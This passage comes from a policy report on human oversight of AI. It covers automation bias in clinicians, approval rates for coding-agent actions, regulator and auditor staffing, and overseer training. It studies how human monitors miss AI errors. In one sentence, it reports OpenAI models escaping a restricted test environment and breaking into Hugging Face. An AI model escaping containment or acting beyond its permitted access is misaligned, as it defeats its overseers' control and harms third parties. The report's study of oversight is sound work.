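| Times AI misled each clinician, over 200 knee scans | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

In all three experiments, the most expert group resisted wrong advice best. But when the advice was right, the three groups of mammogram readers were almost equally accurate. An employer who sees only the average results of a reliable system could conclude that cheaper overseers do just as well, because the difference shows up mainly in the few cases where the system is wrong.

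Years of experience are a poor guide to expertise. The orthopaedic doctors in the knee study had five to ten years of practice and the sports medicine trainees had one to three, but the trainees did better when working alone and were better at resisting wrong advice, presumably because they had learned more about this injury.

The size of the effect in everyday work is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The AI also made 12 errors in 40 cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. The aneurysm result for the most expert group is based on only 30 ratings, apparently from three people.

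Of the three studies, the knee study has the most realistic AI error rate, at about 9% of scans. Wang and colleagues attribute 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made with AI (132 of 290) to automation bias. They counted a mistake as automation bias if the clinician had been right without AI and then gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing wrong AI advice. Some of these 132 changes are probably ordinary inconsistency, because clinicians also moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in about 64 readings where the AI was wrong.

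The AI also corrected 833 diagnoses, about six for each correct one it made wrong. Among the orthopaedic doctors, it corrected 542 and made 68 wrong. Telling these doctors to ignore the tool would have prevented automation bias, but it would also have left their patients with many more wrong diagnoses.

Wrong AI advice can affect what people look at as well as what they decide. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave cancer cases a negative result. Readers looked at those cases less often and for less time. Reminding readers to be sceptical may not be enough, because a reader who has not looked at the tumour has no evidence that the AI is wrong.

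### Wrong advice from people and machines

People also follow wrong advice from other people. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the source of advice matters. They gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such X-rays but have less training. Each doctor received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told half the doctors that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

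Labelling advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, yet they relied on it just as much. Asking overseers whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how they will behave.

Of the radiologists, 27.5% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 28.3% gave the right one both times. Of the other doctors, 41.7% were wrong both times and 17.3% were right both times. The rest of each group were right once, so radiologists gave the right diagnosis in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other doctors in about 38%.

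Gaube and colleagues suggest that some doctors are especially susceptible to wrong advice. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because each doctor saw only two misleading cases. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being right on each case, a quarter would be wrong both times by chance, which is close to the share observed. To identify susceptible overseers, an employer would need to test each one on many more errors.

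The effect of wrong advice also varied by case. It was large on two X-rays with abnormalities in places where doctors often miss them, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Advice is probably most dangerous where the overseer knows least.

### When the system is better than the overseer

These experiments all compare people with one another, but whether a person improves on the system they oversee also depends on how good the system is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

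On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

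| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The people who judged birds corrected many of the AI's mistakes and let it correct some of theirs, while those who judged hotel reviews would have been more accurate if they had accepted all the AI's answers. This fits the idea that sensitivity depends on knowledge of the task, although two examples can't prove it. The type of participant made no significant difference across the 106 experiments, so general expertise seems to matter less than being better than the AI at the specific task.

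Most of those systems were not generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots and software agents. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the older set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI, and by slightly more than before (g = −0.35).

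One of the more encouraging results from 2024 now looks less secure. Where the person was the stronger party, adding generative AI did not clearly improve on the person alone. (AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.)

As systems improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and people's corrections may then do more harm than good on average. People can still be useful as overseers, because a harmless slip and a catastrophe count equally, or nearly so, in that average, while an overseer may be there mainly to prevent the catastrophe. A system that is more accurate overall can still occasionally make a mistake that any specialist would recognise. Few of these experiments seem designed to measure how well people catch that kind of mistake.

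### People who supervise software agents

The evidence on software agents is newer and comes mostly from a company that sells one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default but could switch to automatic approval. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop.

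Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise as slight, and even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

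Nobody recorded which turns contained errors, so the data cannot show whether experienced users are better at telling errors from correct work (a higher d′). Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who find the agent unreliable may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would make experienced users look more trusting.

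Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that did include known errors. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's actions as they went. At some point, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

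Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests. If the testers also rejected about 3% of ordinary requests, their d′ was only about 0.8. By the same rough method, the clinicians in the knee study had a d′ of nearly 3, since they were right on about two-thirds of the scans the AI misread and wrong on less than 1% of the scans it read correctly. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, and some of the requests that real users reject surely deserve rejection, but the testers were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

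Lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers did worse as the session went on, though they almost certainly hadn't forgotten what the commands meant. More likely, many had stopped reading the requests. They also had less to lose than real users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that people do badly.

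Users behave differently when the agent asks them to approve a plan, and reject 39% of plans. Someone who knows what they want but not what each command does can judge a plan more easily than individual commands. But users will reject some plans because they changed their minds or prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they detect errors.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studies expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about their task. An accountant who had never programmed would count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a program had to enforce and noticed when it broke one.

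| | Novices | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that ended in verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| Sessions that ran into trouble and ended in at least partial success | 60% | 80–81% |
| Sessions that ran into trouble and that the user abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare similar kinds of work. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and a background in programming makes less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. If the same holds for oversight, organisations may need many people with a working knowledge of their subject more than they need a few experts.

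That assumption is doubtful, because the study measures whether users got what they wanted, not whether they caught errors. Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, and a user who misses a serious flaw may still confirm that the work succeeded. The expertise rating is also partly circular, because one of the signs Claude looked for was whether the user corrected the agent, and users who do that are likely to get better results.

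### Knowing the subject and knowing the system

An overseer can know the subject, such as how to read a head CT scan, or the AI system, such as which kinds of bleed it tends to miss on those scans. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures.

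Knowledge of the subject raises d′ for every output, while knowledge of the system helps the overseer decide which outputs to suspect. This can help even someone who judges individual outputs badly. Suppose 10 of the 20 errors in the earlier example occur among 50 outputs of a recognisable kind, such as scans of patients who have recently had surgery. An overseer who stops those 50 and approves everything else catches 10 errors and wrongly stops 40 good outputs. The overseer with a d′ of 1 caught half as many errors and wrongly stopped more good outputs.

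The strategy misses the other ten errors. It works only after somebody has found the pattern, which requires records of many cases and people who can judge them. A software update may also change the pattern.

Overseers seem to want this kind of knowledge. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many began by checking every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for points the AI had awarded unjustly, using what they understood of its strengths and weaknesses. The workshops collected opinions and design ideas, so they do not show that the preferred approach caught more errors.

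The knee study offers a more direct test. Before starting, the clinicians saw examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and learned that low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable. The screen showed the AI's confidence for each scan, yet they were still misled most often in the range where it was only 25%.

Wang and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the software withheld its advice on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Misleading events would have fallen by 41.7% and useful corrections by only 3.2%, but total mistakes would have fallen by just 8.6%. Information about the system's weak points was therefore valuable, but the clinicians did not make full use of it themselves. The researchers made the estimate by recombining existing answers, not by running a new experiment, and they used the same scans in which they had found the weak points.

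Explanations and confidence scores give overseers some knowledge of the system, but results on whether they help are mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither significantly affected how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output, though that could be because experiments with explanations differed in other ways.

The evidence that knowing the subject helps overseers catch errors is much stronger than the evidence that knowing the AI system does. In several experiments that compared more and less expert people on the same errors, the more expert group did better each time. The case for knowledge of the system rests on a good theoretical argument and some indirect evidence. None of these experiments compared people who have only one kind of knowledge with people who have both. That comparison would be the best way to find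 out whom an employer short of experts should look for first.

### Experts who defer and experts who overrule

Experts make both of the mistakes that oversight is supposed to prevent. Even the most experienced mammogram readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion they saw was wrong. The knee specialists made 33 mistakes with AI, 14 of them on cases they had diagnosed correctly without it. This raises the question of whether experts are worth paying for.

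The experiments suggest that expertise helps, but how much varies a lot. Compared with the least expert group, the most expert group gave about a third fewer wrong ratings on misleading mammograms and was misled about two-thirds less often in the knee study. With the aneurysm software, the misleading effect disappeared entirely among the most expert readers, though there were very few readers. It would be a mistake for an employer to assume that experts will catch every error, or to conclude from their lapses that anyone could do the job.

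Experts may not notice that they are deferring to an AI. When Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of the clinicians in their study afterwards, all of them denied that the AI had misled them, even though they knew that it made mistakes. They could probably still have passed a written test of the awareness that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for.

Overseers can judge a case correctly and still act on an AI's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents graded breast images and recommended what to do for the patient, sometimes with a wrong risk estimate from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly, they still changed the treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. More knowledge of images would not have helped in those cases, though a senior radiologist might have been more willing to disagree with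 the estimate than a resident still in training.

The opposite mistake, overruling a system that is right, occurred in the knee study on less than 1% of the scans where the AI was correct. The meta-analyses suggest it could matter more where the AI is clearly better than the expert. Hiring a more distinguished expert would help in those cases only if that person can recognise the system's mistakes, which may differ from those of an earlier version.

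## Shortages among regulators and outside auditors

A hospital may choose a radiologist to oversee its AI tool for CT scans who cannot recognise the tool's mistakes. An inspector with only a checklist would not notice, because judging whether the radiologist can do the job requires knowledge of both radiology and AI. If no inspector has that knowledge, the hospital can appear to meet the AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers without doing so.

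Inspectors also influence employers they never visit. The fine that an employer can expect for breaking the rule is:

Expected fine = chance of an inspection × chance that the inspector notices × size of the fine

Suppose an employer saves €100,000 a year by assigning unqualified overseers. The fine would then have to be this large to cancel out the saving:

| Employers inspected each year | Unqualified overseers the inspectors recognise | Fine needed |
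|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | €20 million |
| 1% | 100% | €10 million |
| 10% | 50% | €2 million |
| 10% | 100% | €1 million |

According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, most breaches of the Act carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Only a company with a turnover above roughly €670 million could therefore face the €20 million fine in the first row. Real employers also worry about lawsuits and bad publicity, and many obey the law without calculating anything, so smaller fines would often be enough. But an authority short of inspectors and expertise has to make up for both with larger fines.

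### The AI Office in Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can first demand documents from a developer. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then order the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that withholds information or access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

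The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a slightly higher figure of over 40, out of more than 140 staff in the whole AI Office. Her figures come from a reply to a member of the European Parliament, quoted in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis reports that the two units have 71 people in total, so about half of the office works on enforcement.

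Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the number of staff supervising general-purpose models to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short post on a Czech website. Christoph traces the target to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160.

How ambitious the target is depends on whom it covers. If it covers only the evaluation unit, that unit would have to more than quadruple in size. If it covers both units, the Commission already expects to get most of the way there by adding about 40 posts in 2027, for a total of about 111. At the end of 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff in the whole office, with only around 30 working on the AI Act. If those 30 and the two units' 71 staff do similar work, the office has been adding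 about 25 enforcement staff a year and at that rate would reach 160 in early 2030.

Some of the new staff were not yet in place when enforcement started. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a staff expansion of 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. These are probably the same posts that Politis expects to become available during 2027.

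The Commission also has to fill the posts it creates. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two AI Office staff had moved to the UK's AI Security Institute that year. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Two departures are too few to show a trend, but they would be a noticeable loss for a team of a few dozen specialists. The office was also slow to fill its senior technical posts. More than 100 days into its setup, it had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. It has since appointed the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as chief scientific adviser.

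The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members are appointed for two years and have experience in areas such as frontier AI and technical auditing. The panel can trigger an evaluation by sending the office a formal alert about a serious risk, and the office can appoint panel members to carry it out. Adding 60 experts would more than double the size of the evaluation unit, but most of them presumably have other jobs, and Christoph considers the pool of independent people able to assess frontier models even smaller than the unit.

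Meanwhile, the office's workload has grown. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act made it responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a coding agent sold by the company that trained its model. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

### National authorities

The AI Office would not normally inspect the hospital. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, including most of those that employers, banks and hospitals use. A shortage of inspectors in the 27 member states therefore affects enforcement of the duty to assign competent overseers more than a shortage of evaluators at the AI Office does.

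By March 2026, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the European Commission which body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributes this figure to a European Parliament briefing.

The figure is a better measure of lateness than of capacity. A country can name a contact point without employing anyone who could examine a CT tool, and a country that missed the deadline may still have good inspectors in its medical devices agency. The late countries also have another year to recruit, because the high-risk duties were postponed to December 2027.

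If each of the 27 EU countries needed only ten people who understand both AI and the workplaces that use it, the EU would need 270, almost four times the current staff of the AI Office's two enforcement units. The precedent from data protection is discouraging, since critics have said that some of the national authorities that enforce the EU's privacy law have too few resources and apply the law inconsistently.

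Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports on a proposal for a single agency to make the EU's digital rules work in practice. Such an agency could let several countries share a specialist in a field such as hiring software, though the specialist would still need help from someone who knows the local language and employment law.

### Federal bodies in the United States

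The main US counterpart to the AI Office's evaluation unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. The institute had quickly recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as its head of AI safety. The center's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody had given a reason. His early departure suggests problems in the center's leadership, but it is little evidence of how many people there can test a model.

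The federal government is also taking on new work. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, had held its first meeting. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned the official Emil Michael to set up ways to report incidents. Incident reports are useful only if somebody can investigate them, so the new system will need the same kind of people the AI Office is trying to hire.

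### Auditors in the UK

A government short of inspectors can ask companies to hire outside auditors instead. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in the UK across 524 firms, or about 24 per firm.

That is a large number compared with 36, but it covers many kinds of work. Independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market, and the same document cites an earlier estimate of only 161 UK-based assurance firms. Machine-learning research skills were very rare at the IT consultancies that Schons and colleagues studied, so probably few of the 12,500 could examine the inner workings of a frontier model. Most may never have to, since an auditor who checks whether a hospital's overseers are competent needs to know more about hospitals and less about neural networks.

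Assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find people with the full range of skills they need, which may include machine learning, law, governance and technical standards. Smaller firms in particular have trouble attracting and keeping them. The government gives no figures for pay or vacancies, so qualified people may be scarce, or the firms may be offering too little pay.

Hiring AI auditors is difficult partly because nobody has defined the job or created a qualification for it. A government study with the Alan Turing Institute found that all AI auditors need to understand risks and how to reduce them, regulation and ethics, and the sector they audit. Those who audit a company's governance also need skills such as leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Existing courses in cybersecurity, data science or internal auditing teach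 some of this, but firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses cost too much or have little practical use.

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of auditing:

| | Certify or register people | Certify processes | Accredit firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a customer would learn | This auditor has the necessary skills | This firm's bias audit, for example, follows a recognised method | This firm is competent, impartial and consistent |
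| Main attraction | Gives newcomers a recognised way into the profession | Makes audits by different firms more alike | Gives good firms a mark of credibility |
| Main difficulty | Depends on courses and qualifications that are still missing | Slow, costly and hard to update | Few standards to judge firms against, and very varied services |

It chose to start with people because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Process certification could make a method look settled when experts still disagree about it, and a firm that improved its method might have to get it certified again. There was also a discouraging precedent in cybersecurity, where certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost.

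This reasoning is partly right, since a well-trained auditor can adapt when methods change. But examiners also need a standard to certify auditors against, and the lack of that standard is what makes accreditation difficult too. The government accepts part of this objection. It says an immediate move to a regulated profession may be premature, and has given the preparatory work to a consortium of professional bodies and organisations that set or check standards.

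In its first year, the consortium has to write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a framework of the skills that assurance work requires, and map the information auditors need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors. None of the first-year tasks will directly add auditors, but the skills framework will probably do the most to increase supply, because universities and training companies would know what to teach, and the government plans to use it to decide whether to invest in courses.

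The information map addresses auditors' lack of access to information, which better training for auditors cannot solve. A company may refuse to show an auditor its training data to protect trade secrets, or may never have kept the records the auditor requests. Some audits need only documents, while others need full access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined have tested secure computing environments that let an evaluator examine a system without exposing the company's secrets.

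### Outside evaluators at US AI companies

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies will also form internal safety teams. The deadline implements a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors up to a month before those standards exist.

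Two of the six already have outside evaluators working closely with them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

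In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with four organisations: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. It is unclear whether either arrangement will satisfy the accord.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. METR's access is closer to a bank examiner's than its authority is, because an examiner works for the government and the bank cannot remove them, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

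METR's presence at both companies suggests that there are few highly trusted evaluators. If all six companies wanted teams of six, they would need 36 people, as many as the AI Office's whole evaluation unit. The field has about 600 technical safety researchers, so finding 36 is possible, though Nvidia mainly makes chips and would need auditors with different skills. Finding organisations that companies, governments and critics all trust is harder. A large consultancy could provide people quickly, but few of its staff would know how to test a frontier model.

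When two companies share METR as an evaluator, its staff may recognise a failure at one because they have seen it at the other, if confidentiality rules let them use what they know. But if METR's methods miss some kind of dangerous behaviour, they could miss it at both companies. An evaluator that depends on a few companies for access may also hesitate to criticise one of them harshly. OpenAI's use of four organisations reduces the risk of missing dangerous behaviour more than the risk that evaluators will soften their criticism.

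### Complaints, delays and borrowed expertise

An authority with few staff has to choose its cases. AI Founders predicts that enforcement with 36 officials will be selective and driven by complaints, and tells Czech companies that their main short-term risk is being reported. The post addresses firms that use AI in healthcare and hiring, which those officials mostly do not inspect, but the prediction is at least as plausible for a national authority with a handful of inspectors.

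Regulators normally choose which cases to pursue, and the AI Office has a reasonable method for choosing among developers. The Commission has said that it will place more trust in companies that sign its voluntary code of practice and send more information requests to those that don't. Meta is the most prominent developer that hasn't signed. Focusing on companies that haven't signed saves staff time, though signing the code doesn't prove that a company follows it.

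Complaints are a poor guide to failures of human oversight. If the CT tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the patient may never find out, and a rejected job applicant rarely knows how closely anyone looked at the software's ranking. Colleagues who see overseers approve every case within seconds are the most likely to know. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, and an equivalent for employees of deployers would probably reveal more about bad oversight than complaints from the public.

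A shortage of qualified staff can also slow a regulator down, although other causes of delay are hard to rule out. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of safety incidents, including their number and their effects on the EU.

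A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement of the EU AI Act. It also noted that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left the office's authority over the Hugging Face attack unclear. More investigators could have asked questions sooner, but the office's authority would still have been unclear.

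The third effect is that regulators depend on the companies they supervise. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. The AI Office receives the results, but the companies do not have to identify these decisions as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling developers how to choose. It could also help a small team, because comparing two companies' answers to the same question takes less expertise than working out the right answer.

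Three organisations, including Pour Demain, made a related complaint in a separate open letter to EU leaders in November. The Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the signatories want the EU to be able to check such claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

Regulators can reduce this dependence by hiring the developers' former employees. They know which questions to ask, but they may share their old employer's assumptions or hope to return there. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would let officials see much more. But if each team had six people, as METR's does at Anthropic, the AI Office's evaluation unit could cover six companies only if it did nothing else.

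### What small expert teams can do

Oversight may not require a large staff, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models and a small team of excellent people could get to know all of them. The Centre for Future Generations reported that, less than three months after its founding, the UK's institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies. This shows that a government can recruit quickly when it tries, though the staff's experience doesn't guarantee results.

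The UK institute had expertise but no law behind it, whereas the AI Office has strong legal powers. Writing a demand for documents takes the office far less work than answering it takes the company. Powers also affect companies that the regulator has not yet investigated. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Within months of the law's main duties taking effect, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says that platforms which might have treated the law as a formality began to take it more seriously.

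This precedent is better evidence for strong powers than for small teams, because the officials who enforced the Digital Services Act had years of experience with competition cases and more colleagues to help them. Even with strong powers, someone has to read what a company sends back and notice what is missing. A small team can do that for a few developers if its members are good enough, so pay and recruitment are more urgent than reaching any particular headcount.

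The argument does not apply to the employers who use AI. Suppose a national authority has ten inspectors, and each completes one thorough inspection a week for 45 weeks of the year, for a total of 450. In a country where 45,000 organisations use high-risk systems, that is 1% a year. At that rate, a fine would have to be at least €10 million to cancel out a saving of €100,000. To inspect 10%, the authority would need 100 inspectors, or would have to cut each inspection to half a day, leaving little time for anything beyond a checklist.

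## What training for overseers involves and how well it works

A hospital that can't hire a radiologist who already understands its CT tool has to train one. The AI Act calls for overseers with the necessary training but leaves the content to the employer, so the hospital has to decide what the radiologist should learn to do and how to test it.

### What an overseer has to learn

Above all, the radiologist has to be able to read head CTs, which takes years to learn. A short course can test that ability but can't replace it. It can teach the rest:

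- how this tool fails, for example which kinds of bleed it tends to miss;
- what its signals mean, such as whether nine in ten of the scans it marks as 90% likely to show a bleed really do;
- when to override an output, when to alert somebody else, and how to switch the tool off without losing track of the waiting scans;
- how to resist automation bias.

Someone who oversees a software agent needs the same kinds of knowledge, but has to read a log of the agent's steps and the results of its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who tried this ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect with no visible symptoms. They were about equally confident on every task, although they detected far more defects on some than on others. A useful exercise would be to ask trainees, before they run anything, which check would fail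 if the work were wrong.

A clearer log may not make overseers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

No course can provide some of the conditions for good oversight. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists knowledge, the power to intervene, control over one's own actions, and the right intentions. Training mostly adds knowledge, and does little for an overseer who is exhausted, has stopped caring because of bad working conditions, or has no permission to stop the system.

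### A course for a radiologist

The course below is an illustration for a radiologist who already reads head CTs. It assumes three minutes per scan.

| Part | Exercise | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading unaided | Report 40 old scans without the tool | 2 |
| How the tool fails | Study its past errors, then predict for 40 new scans whether it will be right | 3 |
| Reading its signals | Compare the probabilities it gave with how often there was a bleed | 1 |
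| Intervening | Rehearse an override, an urgent call and a shutdown with scans waiting | 2 |
| Practice on seeded errors | Read 100 scans, 20 of them with a wrong output, and get feedback after each | 5 |
| Final test | Read 200 new scans, half of them with a wrong output | 10 |

Parts of this training have precedents in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first, look for contradictions between the AI's advice and the patient's condition, and practise on simulations with deliberately wrong advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then did an exercise with a chatbot.

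In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) recommend seeding errors wherever natural ones are too rare to test people on. A hospital, for example, would take an old scan whose diagnosis is certain and show it with a wrong output from its AI tool. They point out that software testers already plant faults, and that nuclear reactor operators practise simulated emergencies every year.

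A reasonable pass mark would be to catch at least 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and overrule no more than 10 of the 100 right ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1. The limit on false alarms is needed because a radiologist who overruled every output would catch all 100 errors.

The test is long because too many weak candidates would pass a short one. A radiologist who catches 65% of errors on average would have about a 12% chance of passing a test with 20 errors and a pass mark of 16, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance with 100 errors and a pass mark of 80. Gan and Gan calculate that even a test with 100 wrong and 100 right cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, so someone who scores 2.1 could have a true d′ anywhere between about 1.6 and 2.6.

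How hard the planted errors are to spot also matters. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A hospital that tests radiologists only on large, obvious bleeds will pass some who would miss small ones, so it should use the tool's real errors when it has enough of them.

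Passing the test doesn't show that the radiologist will do as well on an ordinary day, when errors are far rarer and easier to miss.

### Warnings compared with experience

Seeing a system fail during training seems to work better than being told that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this in 2008 with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair.

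In the first of two four-hour sessions, the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. In the second, they were all told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and stayed silent during the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid fail. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about eight people and two people. When the aid missed another fault later, only 22% of the warned group overlooked it, apparently because they had learned more from seeing one real failure than from the warning.

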